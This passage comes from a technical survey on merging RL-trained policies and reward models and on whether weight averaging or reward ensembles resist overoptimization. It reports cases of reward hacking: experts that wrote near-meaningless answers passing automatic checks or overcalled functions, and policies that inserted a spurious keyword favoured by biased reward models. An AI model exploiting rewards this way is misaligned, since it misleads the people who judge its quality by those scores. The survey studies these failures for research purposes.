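These experiments can't show whether soups resist overoptimization. The reward models that trained the policies also scored them, and the policies generated only 16 to 32 tokens per response during training, so they could do little to exploit a preference for length. In image captioning, however, Rame and colleagues merged policies trained on two measures of overlap with human captions, and the soups scored above the straight line between the two policies' scores on measures that neither policy had trained on. But all these measures compare a caption with the same human captions, so they probably share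 flaws.

### Where merging loses to joint training

Soups do worst when the rewards conflict. In captioning, joint training beat the soup when one of the rewards was METEOR, and optimizing METEOR lowered the other scores. Rame and colleagues suggest that policies trained on conflicting rewards move further apart, which can break linear connectivity. They also suggest that the rewards may be sensitive to different weights, while a soup uses the same $\lambda$ for every weight.

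Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate the second problem with a model that has only two weights, $x$ and $y$, and the rewards

$$r_1=-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2,\qquad r_2=-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2.$$

The best weights for $r_1$ are $(1,1)$ and the best for $r_2$ are $(3,-1)$. A user who values the rewards equally would do best at $(2,-0.6)$, where the average reward is −2.6. The equal soup is at $(2,0)$ and scores −3.5. Tuning $\lambda$ to give the second policy 5/7 of the weight raises the score to −2.86, which recovers about 70% of the loss. This is the highest score any soup can reach, and it falls short of −2.6 because the optimum is not on the line between the two policies.

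Xie and colleagues' method, Bone Soup, trains each policy on a mixture of all the rewards, with one reward weighted at 60% to 80%. It then solves for the merging weights that match the user's preferences. In the example, policies trained on 60:40 mixtures average to about $(2,-0.58)$, almost exactly the optimum. The table shows the area of the trade-off that each method covers for Llama-2 7B, where larger is better. Logit mixing combines the outputs of the policies that Rewarded Soups merges.

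| Trade-off | Rewarded Soups | Logit mixing | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful and harmless | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpful and humorous | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Two rewards for summaries | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

Mixing weights and mixing logits gave nearly equal results, so the network's nonlinearity doesn't explain why Rewarded Soups did worse. The problem seems to be the single-reward policies it merges. Bone Soup also extrapolates its merged policies further from the SFT model, with $\alpha$ tuned on validation data, and its merging weights can be negative. For a user who cares only about the first of two rewards, policies trained on 60:40 and 40:60 mixes of the rewards get weights of 3 and −2. Some of Bone Soup's lead may therefore come from optimizing the rewards harder, since the policies weren't compared at equal KL.

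Rewarded Soups lost most clearly on long answers scored for three objectives: factual accuracy, relevance and completeness. Joint training gave a better trade-off throughout, and Bone Soup gave a better one still. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) reports a similar result for supervised fine-tuning, where merging models trained on single objectives often produced sharp trade-offs. Models were easier to merge when each was trained on a mixture weighted towards one objective. *VC-Soup* (2026) addresses conflicts by filtering the examples for consistency between values before training and merging.

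Joint training with fixed reward weights can miss Pareto-optimal policies. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute the same limit to merging. Suppose three policies have average rewards of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). The middle policy is Pareto-optimal, but no weighted sum ranks it first. If the weights sum to 1, it always scores 0.4, while at least one of the extreme policies scores 0.5 or more. Choosing between the extreme policies at random with equal probability would average 0.5 on both rewards, but each answer would still serve only one goal.

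### Separate experts in a deployed model

A recent comparison at larger scale favours merging. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training*, Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues (2026) adapted the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B for more than 200 applications within one company. They used reinforcement learning to train separate experts from one SFT model for general chat, instruction following and calling software functions, then merged the experts with spherical interpolation.

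Tsymboi and colleagues first tried joint training on an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on the instruction and function-calling rewards together raised the instruction score from 0.731 to 0.801 but lowered the function-calling score from 61.2 to 54.5. Adding the chat reward restored the function-calling score, but the instruction score fell to 0.687. The only competitive joint run started from a model already trained on the chat reward and used 1.7 times the training budget. They report similar problems with joint training at 32 billion parameters.

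The merged model scored 69.6 on the company's chat benchmark, compared with 66.0 for the SFT model and 70.7 for the chat expert, so it kept about three quarters of the expert's gain. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) also found that models trained with reinforcement learning merge better than supervised ones. Plain averaging across different tasks reduced the performance of the reinforcement-learning models by 17% on average, compared with 22% for the supervised models.

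Each expert learned to exploit its reward in a different way. The instruction expert wrote minimal, nearly meaningless answers that passed the automatic checks, the function expert called a function whenever it was unclear whether one was needed, and the chat expert became wordy. Tsymboi and colleagues corrected each exploit during training, so the results don't show whether merging alone would have diluted them.

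Their correction for the instruction expert is close to a conservative rule, because an answer must both pass the checks and score well under a reward model to earn a high reward. An answer that passes the checks still receives a penalty if the reward model scores it below the average for a stronger model's answers to the same prompt.

### Several reward models for one goal

*Rewarded soups* also includes an experiment much like a reward ensemble. Rame and colleagues trained four policies to be helpful assistants, each on a different open reward model. The reward models all scored answers for adequacy but differed in architecture and training. An equal average of the policies balanced the four rewards well. The experiment had no gold reward, so it doesn't show whether the average avoided errors that the separate policies learned.

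The formula for $\pi_\lambda$ implies that an equal average approximates the mean rule. An exploit that gets a higher score from only one of $N$ reward models therefore keeps $1/N$ of that advantage.

Suppose every model gives a sound answer a reward of 1. A flawed answer gets 0.5 from all but one of the models and $e$ from the one it exploits. The average ranks the flawed answer first only if

$$0.5+\frac{e-0.5}{N}>1,\qquad\text{that is, if}\quad e>\frac{N+1}{2}.$$

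Two reward models can tolerate a mistaken reward of up to 1.5, five up to 3, and ten up to 5.5. If all the models give the flawed answer the same excessive reward, adding more makes no difference.

Policies trained with different reward models may still make similar errors. Hamidieh and colleagues trained 20 policies from a 0.6-billion-parameter model on different programmed rewards, such as formality and variety of vocabulary. The changes in weights were nearly orthogonal, but the changes in the policies' log-probabilities varied along only about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. Policies can therefore differ less in behavior than in their weights or rewards. If this also holds for learned rewards, a soup has fewer independent errors to cancel than one would expect from the number of reward models.

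A soup may also improve only because averaging changes its distance from the reference model. Hamidieh and colleagues point out that weakly correlated log-ratios partly cancel when averaged, which leaves the mixture closer to the reference model. In some experiments they scaled the mixture back up to compensate, and a fair test of a soup needs a similar control.

The best evidence about a known reward error comes from the appendix to WARP, where Ramé and colleagues merged their length-penalized run with one trained without the penalty. The merged policy wrote shorter answers than policies trained without the penalty and had a better curve of learned reward against KL. Ramé and colleagues suggest that training on different rewards made the policies more diverse, which helped the merge.

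Under the linear approximation, however, this merge is equivalent to training one policy with half the length penalty, since only one of the two rewards includes it. A single run with half the penalty would be a useful control, but the appendix doesn't include one. The penalty also targeted a flaw the researchers knew about. An ensemble is more useful if it can guard against flaws nobody has identified.

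### Why fixed weights can't take the minimum

The worst-case rule can take the reward from different reward models for different responses, whereas a soup uses the same $\lambda$ for every response. In the next example, response A is sound, B exploits the first reward model, and C exploits the second.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model 1 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Reward model 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
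| Weighted average | 1 | $4\lambda$ | $4(1-\lambda)$ |
| Minimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Let $\lambda$ be the weight on the first model. A would have the highest weighted average reward only if $\lambda$ were both below 1/4 and above 3/4, which is impossible. At every $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, B or C has a weighted average reward of at least 2, so the soup's most likely response is always an exploit.

If the reference model gives the three responses equal probability and $\beta=1$, the equal soup gives the sound response, A, 16% and each exploit 42%. A policy trained on the minimum of the rewards gives A 58% and each exploit 21%. Averaging weakens both exploits, but each still has a higher average reward than A.

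### Choosing merging weights by the lowest reward

Rame and colleagues choose $\lambda$ to maximize the user's reward. A more cautious developer could choose it to maximize the lowest of the average rewards:

$$\max_\lambda\;\min_i\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda}[r_i(x,y)].$$

This needs no further training, only sample answers from each candidate soup and a score for each answer from every reward model. When goals conflict, it prevents a soup from doing very well on one goal by neglecting another. When several reward models measure the same goal, it can reduce the influence of a policy that most of them score low.

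The earlier example with three responses shows how much this can help. Suppose each of the three policies had its own reward model, and only the first model had the error, with rewards of (1, 3, 0) where the other two had (1, 0, 0). The equal soup gives the good response a probability of 42%. If the developer measures each reward relative to its average under the reference model, maximizing the lowest average reward reduces the first policy's share of the soup from a third to about a fifth. This raises the good response's probability to 49%, still below the 58% under the worst-case rule.

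Like the worst-case rule, this choice requires the rewards to have a common zero. If the faulty model's scores were all 10 points lower, its average would be the lowest for every soup. A developer maximizing the lowest average would then be maximizing the faulty reward, and would select the faulty policy alone, which gives the good response a probability of only 11%. Differences in scale can distort the choice similarly.

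Even when the reward models' scores are well matched, comparing policies by their lowest average reward can favour the wrong one. When B and C exploit different reward models, the equal soup averages 1.84 under both. The policy trained on the minimum reward averages 1.42 under both, although it is far more likely to give the sound response. The soup's averages are high because of exploits that each score 4 under one model and 0 under the other. The developer averages over responses before taking the minimum, which hides this disagreement.

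The developer could instead take the minimum for each sampled response and then average:

$$\max_\lambda\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda}\big[\min_i r_i(x,y)\big].$$

By this measure, the equal soup scores 0.16 and the policy trained on the minimum scores 0.58. The reference model scores 0.33, so a developer who included it among the candidates would choose it over all the soups. That choice avoids the harm from the exploits but gives up any benefit from training. To raise the probability of the sound response above 33%, the developer would have to apply the minimum during training or while generating answers, because no weighted average of these two policies and the reference model can do it.

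## Merged policies compared with explicit ensembles

An explicit ensemble keeps its models separate, so it can use the lowest score any member gives a response, and that member can differ from one response to the next. A merged policy can't do this because it has only one set of weights. But separate models need more storage and compute, and they protect against reward errors only if the members make different errors.

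### Reward ensembles with noisy labels

Coste and colleagues recreated Gao and colleagues' set-up with open models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, served as the gold reward and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers trained much smaller proxy reward models on these labels. In half of the experiments, they first reversed 25% of the labels, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate. They then optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against either a single reward model or five reward models combined by the mean, worst-case or variance-penalized rule.

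The best-of-$n$ experiments used up to 12,500 responses per prompt. Ensembles improved the final gold reward over the average single reward model by up to about 30% when the labels were clean, and by 70% to 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With the noisy labels, the mean rule led to overoptimization, but the two conservative rules did not.

Reinforcement learning gives a better test of relocation because the researchers also varied the KL penalty. Without a penalty, the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of gold reward. With noisy labels, a single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2 to eliminate overoptimization, which significantly reduced the gold reward. The conservative rules matched or beat the average single reward model at every penalty tested. If an ensemble only moved the policy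 back along the same curve, the single model should have reached the same gold reward at some penalty.

The gains persisted when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy, so the gains don't depend on using small members. The members also don't have to be complete networks. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gave one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model three output heads, which share almost all of their weights but still produce separate scores. This reached about the same gold reward as three full reward models.

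As in the TPMM-DPO experiments, randomly reversed labels are an easier test than a bias that pushes all the members the same way.

### Errors that survive an ensemble

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real preference data and varied how much the ensemble members had in common. They pre-trained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries consistent with a news article.

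The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out preference data. At the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. The models disagreed much more on text that optimization had selected. In both summarization and dialogue, two reward models from different pre-training runs chose different best responses out of 16 more than half the time. Models that shared a pre-training run agreed more, and they overrated the responses that one of them had selected. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement further, especially with a weak KL penalty.

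Ensembles of five reward models from different pre-training runs generalized better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both beat single models. Taking the minimum of the members' rewards generally did worse than taking their mean, median or mean minus one standard deviation. Rules such as the minimum need the members' rewards to have a common zero, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a term to the training loss that kept the sum of the two rewards in each pair close to zero.

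Some faults persisted even with the more diverse ensembles. Summaries became too short when the reward measured factual consistency and too long when it measured summary quality, and assistants overused formulaic answer formats. All the ensemble members made similar errors in scoring these responses, so no way of combining their scores could correct those errors.

The result is a particular problem for weight averaging. Linear mode connectivity generally requires models to share a pre-trained starting point, so merging can only combine the less diverse kind of models. An explicit ensemble can also include models with different pre-training, architectures or sizes.

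### When the covariance of errors lets averaging help

Afrin and Shihab show why disagreement is an incomplete warning of error. Suppose $J$ reward models have errors of variance $\sigma^2$ with an average correlation of $\rho$, and any constant offset for a prompt is the same in every model. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance among their scores for a response, is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}\,(1-\rho).$$

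This and the error variance of the mean, given earlier, always add up to $\sigma^2$. So at a fixed $\sigma^2$, the ensemble's average is least reliable when its members disagree least. The table shows this for five members with $\sigma^2=1$. The effective number of members, $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$, is the number of members with uncorrelated errors that would give an equally accurate mean.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective number of members |
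|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 1.1 |

Detecting an error that all the members share requires information from outside the ensemble. If every reward model gives long answers one extra point, their scores are the same as they would be if long answers really were one point better.

Afrin and Shihab also bound the harm from searching for a high score. If a developer samples $K$ responses and keeps the one with the highest mean reward, its expected quality falls short of the best response in the sample by at most

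$$2\sqrt{2v\log K},$$

where $v$ bounds the variance of the mean's error and the errors have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Going from 16 responses to 256 doubles $\log K$ and raises the bound by 41%. Going from one reward model to five multiplies it by 0.45 when the errors are uncorrelated, but only by 0.77 when their correlation is 0.5. More members therefore help most when their errors are nearly independent.

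The relevant correlation is the one on responses the policy currently produces. The bound can cover a search that adapts to earlier scores only if the errors remain as well behaved after each step. Preference training easily breaks this condition because it moves the policy towards unfamiliar text. Eisenstein and colleagues saw disagreement grow during reinforcement learning, which is direct evidence that errors change as the policy moves.

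The same analysis applies to a merged policy to the extent that it follows the mean rule. Merging also discards the members' separate scores, so a developer who keeps only the merged weights can no longer measure how much the members disagree.

### PEPO, an ensemble of DPO policies

PEPO (Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization), described earlier, is the explicit ensemble method closest to merging DPO policies. In this method, Barla and colleagues train $L$ policies on separate parts of the preference data. The policies share a frozen backbone and differ only in small LoRA adapters, so an ensemble needs little more memory than one model.

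Each member minimizes a modified DPO loss,

$$-\log\sigma(m+\lambda),$$

where $m$ is the implicit-reward margin between the preferred and rejected responses and $\lambda$ is positive. The shift lets the policy fit a given preference with a smaller margin. In the theoretical version, $\lambda$ depends on the amount of data. If one response beats another in 9 comparisons out of 10, ordinary DPO fits a margin of $\log 9\approx2.2$, while the pessimistic loss fits $\log 3\approx1.1$. With 900 wins out of 1,000, the two margins are almost equal.

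PEPO then combines the members with

$$\pi_{\text{out}}(y\mid x)\propto\min_\ell\;\pi_\ell(y\mid x)\,e^{-\zeta_\ell(x)}.$$

The correction $\zeta_\ell(x)$ is member $\ell$'s log-ratio, averaged over responses to the same prompt in the other members' data. It gives the implicit rewards a common zero, which the worst-case rule needs.

Normalizing this formula would require a sum over all possible responses. PEPO avoids the sum by rejection sampling. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's own probability. If it rejects the response, it draws another. Ignoring the correction, if the chosen member assigns a response a probability of 84% and the least supportive member assigns it 21%, PEPO accepts the response a quarter of the time.

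#### The guarantee

Barla and colleagues prove that PEPO can compete with any policy whose responses the data cover well. They measure coverage by

$$C^*=\mathbb{E}_x\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)^2}{\pi_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi^*$ is the policy used for comparison and $\pi_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution that produced the responses in the dataset. With $N$ preference pairs, PEPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is at most of order $\sqrt{C^*/N}$, multiplied by factors for the size of the problem and the range of the rewards. The corresponding guarantee for DPO depends on the worst value of this coverage measure over all policies.

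A small experiment in the PEPO paper shows the difference. The dataset contains three responses with probabilities of 4%, 93% and 3%, and the second is the best. $C^*$ is $1/0.93\approx1.1$ for a policy that always gives the second response and $1/0.03\approx33$ for one that always gives the third. DPO has to estimate the rare responses accurately or it may choose one that it has overrated, while PEPO only has to avoid overrating them.

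The proof covers finite sets of prompts and responses, with a separate probability for each response. It requires $L\ge\frac72\log(|\mathcal X||\mathcal Y|^2/\delta)$ members, where $|\mathcal X|$ and $|\mathcal Y|$ are the numbers of prompts and responses and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. Even for one prompt with 20 responses, it requires 32 members at $\delta=0.05$. The language-model experiments used two to four members, so the guarantee doesn't cover their results, though it does explain the design.

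#### Disagreement and distance from the reference

The three-response problem also tests whether distance from the reference model can replace disagreement as a sign of uncertainty. Barla and colleagues compared PEPO with $\chi^2$PO, a DPO variant that penalizes large departures from the reference model more heavily than KL does. When the reference model matched the data distribution, both methods beat DPO. They then changed the reference model so that it gave 99.95% probability to a poor response and almost none to the best one.

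Now $\chi^2$PO failed, because it treated the best response's high reward as unreliable. PEPO found the best response once it had enough data, since its members had all been trained on many comparisons that involved it. Interpolating towards the reference model has the same weakness as $\chi^2$PO here, because it undoes a large change whether the evidence for it is strong or weak.

#### Experiments with language models

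Barla and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and one of 34 billion on UltraFeedback. After each pass over the data, Llama-3-70B-Instruct compared the policy's answers to the 805 AlpacaEval prompts with the initial model's answers. DPO's win rate rose for the first few passes and then dropped significantly. PEPO's win rate rose and then levelled off when the ensemble had two members for the 7-billion-parameter models and three for Llama. Adding more members made the 7-billion-parameter models worse, because each member had less data.

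Some of this stability may come from less training. With three members, each one sees a third of the data per pass, so after three passes it has made only as many updates as DPO makes in one pass. The win rates at each method's best pass are less sensitive to this difference. The comparison below is with $\chi^2$PO and with DPO plus a supervised loss, both of which aim to prevent overoptimization.

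| Model | PEPO | $\chi^2$PO | DPO plus supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 76.1% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 87.2% | 82.8% | 72.4% |

The standard errors are 1.2 to 1.6 points, so PEPO's lead is unlikely to be sampling noise in the prompts, though each result comes from a single training seed. The judge is also a different model from GPT-4, which labelled the training data. But the plots show win rate by passes over the data, not by KL, so we can't tell from them how far each policy had moved.

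Most of these results also use a faster approximation, which takes the lowest probability any member gives at each token and omits the correction $\zeta_\ell$. Barla and colleagues argue that the approximation is even more pessimistic than the exact rule. But without a common zero, the minimum can favour the wrong response, as it did in the earlier example with one faulty run.

#### The cost of generating answers

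The exact rule becomes very slow because the members diverge during training and the acceptance rate falls towards zero. The program often reached its limit of about 16 attempts per answer. A softer rule replaces the minimum with the mean probability minus a multiple of the standard deviation. The guarantee still holds if the multiple is $\sqrt{L-1}$, but 0.1 worked better in practice. The table gives the approximate time for one AlpacaEval evaluation of the 8-billion-parameter model on an A100 graphics card.

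| Method | Attempts per answer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum at each token | 1 | 1.25 hours |
| Rejection sampling, mean minus 0.1 standard deviations | 1.2 | 4 hours |
| Rejection sampling, minimum | up to 16 | 80 hours |

After one pass over the data with Llama, the softer rejection rule gave the best win rate, and the token-level minimum came close in much less time. DPO was the fastest because it runs only one model. PEPO also doesn't produce a single set of weights, so a developer can't easily train its output policy further. A merged policy is a single model, so it avoids both the extra running time and the difficulty with further training.

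#### What weight averaging lacks

A developer could train policies on separate parts of the data with PEPO's pessimistic loss and then average their weights. This would keep every part of PEPO except the minimum over the policies, which seems to matter most. Barla and colleagues regard that minimum as PEPO's main source of pessimism. In the large experiments they set $\lambda$ to a constant 0.1, and other values made no substantial difference.

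Training the policies on separate data before merging would still help by making their errors from random labels more independent, but it would not help with a bias that runs through the whole dataset.

### Averaging the weights of reward models

The closest direct comparison between averaging weights and averaging outputs concerns reward models. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from the same pre-trained network to rank summaries of Reddit posts, using labels from PaLM-L, a large language model. They varied the data order, learning rate and other settings between models, then averaged the models' weights. The resulting model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model.

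For two reward models, averaging weights and averaging outputs gave nearly the same accuracy on summaries from new policies, as the linear approximation would predict. But when Ramé and colleagues reversed 25% of the training labels, the weight average reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than the output average did, and it was more accurate on new summaries by at most about two percentage points.

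They explain this with a simplified two-layer network in which each run learns a given feature with probability $p$. Averaging the outputs of many runs scales the feature's contribution by $p$. Averaging their weights scales it by $p^2$, because this weakens both the layer that detects the feature and the layer that converts it into a score. Weight averaging therefore almost removes features that only a few runs learn, such as those that help memorize wrong labels.

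This could make a weight average more resistant to one member's errors than the mean rule, but this resistance is not the same as conservatism. The table shows the results of applying the simplified network to five reward models.

| Effect of a feature on the score | Average of outputs | Average of weights | Minimum of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model adds 1 point | +0.2 | +0.04 | 0 |
| One model subtracts 1 point | −0.2 | −0.04 | −1 |
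| All five models add 1 point | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The weight average almost removes a mistaken bonus or a justified penalty that only one model gives, whereas the minimum applies that penalty in full. None of the three removes a bonus that all five models share.

#### Results under a control reward

Ramé and colleagues then optimized policies against each kind of reward and measured quality with a separate, larger control reward model that had different pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the control reward rose and then collapsed as KL grew. Averaging the weights of more reward models raised the curve of control reward against KL. Across three strengths of KL penalty, the weight average also did best at a weaker penalty and a higher KL than a single reward model did. This is good evidence that averaging reward models does more than move the policy along the same curve.

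The weight average of two reward models beat the average of the same two models' outputs, both in reinforcement learning and in best-of-$n$ sampling. When PaLM-L judged the summaries, a policy trained on the weight average of six models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained on the best single model. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed the decline in performance but did not raise the peak, perhaps because the four extra models were less accurate.

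To limit cost, the output ensemble had only two members and used only the mean rule, so the experiment doesn't compare weight averaging with conservative rules. Ramé and colleagues point out that an output ensemble could also use disagreement between its members to limit the policy's drift. They add that in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, simple averaging often did about as well as rules that used disagreement. PaLM-L was both the labeller and a judge, so the win rates can't be used to detect PaLM-L's biases.

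These results may not transfer fully to merged policies. Ramé and colleagues suggest extending their method to DPO, where averaging the implicit reward models amounts to averaging the policies. Under the linear approximation, training one policy on an averaged reward gives the same result as averaging policies trained on separate rewards. In practice, averaging the rewards first weakens each reward model's errors throughout training, whereas policies trained separately each exploit one reward model's errors at full strength before the merge.

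#### A bias that every member shares

Ramé and colleagues warn that if every reward model relies on the length of a summary, their average probably will too. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested WARM on such a case. In their preference data, the better answers also tended to contain an irrelevant keyword, so reward models learned to favour both quality and the keyword. A policy trained with WARM learned to use the keyword in every answer. Policies trained with two other robust reward models used it in at most 59% and 67% of answers, but their answers also improved less in quality.

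The WARM policy won more than 90% of comparisons with the initial one, so a developer who measured only quality would have judged it a success. Hahm and colleagues also tried four outside reward models that did not favour the keyword. Best-of-$n$ sampling with these models still made the keyword more common, because the initial policy's better answers contained it. Even an ensemble of unbiased reward models can therefore strengthen a bias that correlates with quality in the policy's own responses.

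### A test that separates conservatism from relocation

A decisive test of merged policies needs reward errors that the researchers control. They could label the preference pairs with a gold reward model, as Gao and colleagues did, and then add errors to some of the labels. In one version, each policy's data would have a different error, such as favouring long answers, bulleted lists or flattery. In the other, every policy's data would favour long answers.

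The researchers would then plot gold reward against KL for four kinds of policy:

- each member on its own, with its task vector scaled down and up
- the merged policy, scaled over the same range
- an output-level ensemble that averages the members' logits
- an output-level ensemble that takes the minimum, as PEPO does

Scaling requires no further training, so producing the first two curves only needs generating and scoring answers. For the minimum, the acceptance rate gives the missing normalizing constant, which the researchers can use to estimate the KL.

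If merging only moves the policy, its curve will coincide with those of the single members, and if it follows the mean rule, its curve will match that of the averaged logits. A merged curve clearly above the averaged logits and close to the minimum when the members have different errors would be evidence of conservatism. When all members have the same error, no method has the information to correct it, so any advantage that merging keeps must come from removing training noise.

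The earlier three-response example shows why the test needs every member as a baseline. The table gives the probability of the good response after scaling each policy to a KL of about 0.08.

| Policy | One faulty run of three | Same error in all three |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty run | 28% | 28% |
| Average result of the three separate runs | 45% | 28% |
| Merged policy, or averaged logits | 42% | 28% |
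| Minimum | 53% | 28% |

At equal KL, the merged policy does slightly worse than a run picked at random, because one large error dominates the average. It still seems much better than the faulty run alone, so merging here reduces the risk of a very bad result without improving the expected one. If the runs' errors were similar in size and affected different responses, they would partly cancel, and the merged policy could beat every individual run.

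Afrin and Shihab prove that independent noise in the gold reward, the score used to measure quality, cannot be distinguished from an error shared by all the members, because the same noise enters every estimate of their errors. Researchers who rely on a language-model judge could therefore overestimate how much error the members share. A second quality score with independent errors corrects this, and works best if it comes from a different kind of source, such as a program that checks answers.

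### Which conditions the merging studies met

The table covers the main merging methods, ExPO's extrapolation, and WARM, which merges reward models.

| Method | Outside measure of quality | Comparison at equal KL | Scaled single run as baseline | Output-level ensemble as baseline | Different and shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WARP | Final policies only | Learned reward only | Learned reward only | No | No |
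| ExPO | Automatic judge | No | Method is itself a scaled run | No | No |
| Rewarded Soups | Image captions only | No | No | Mixed logits, in *Bone Soups* | Not controlled |
| TPMM-DPO | Automatic judge | No | No | No | Random label errors only |
| SALSA | Automatic judge | No | No | Two separate KL penalties | No |
| WARM | Control reward and judge | Yes | Does not apply | Mean of two models | Random label errors only |

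None of these studies meets all the conditions. WARP comes closest among those that merge policies, because it compares the merge with an interpolated single run over a range of KL, but it scores both with the reward used to train the policies. WARM includes an outside reward and an output-level ensemble, but does not directly evaluate merged policies.

PEPO would be a convenient starting point for the full test. Its members share a backbone, so researchers could average their adapters' weight changes and compare the resulting policy with the minimum over the same members. They would still need to measure KL and add a version in which every part of the data contains the same error.
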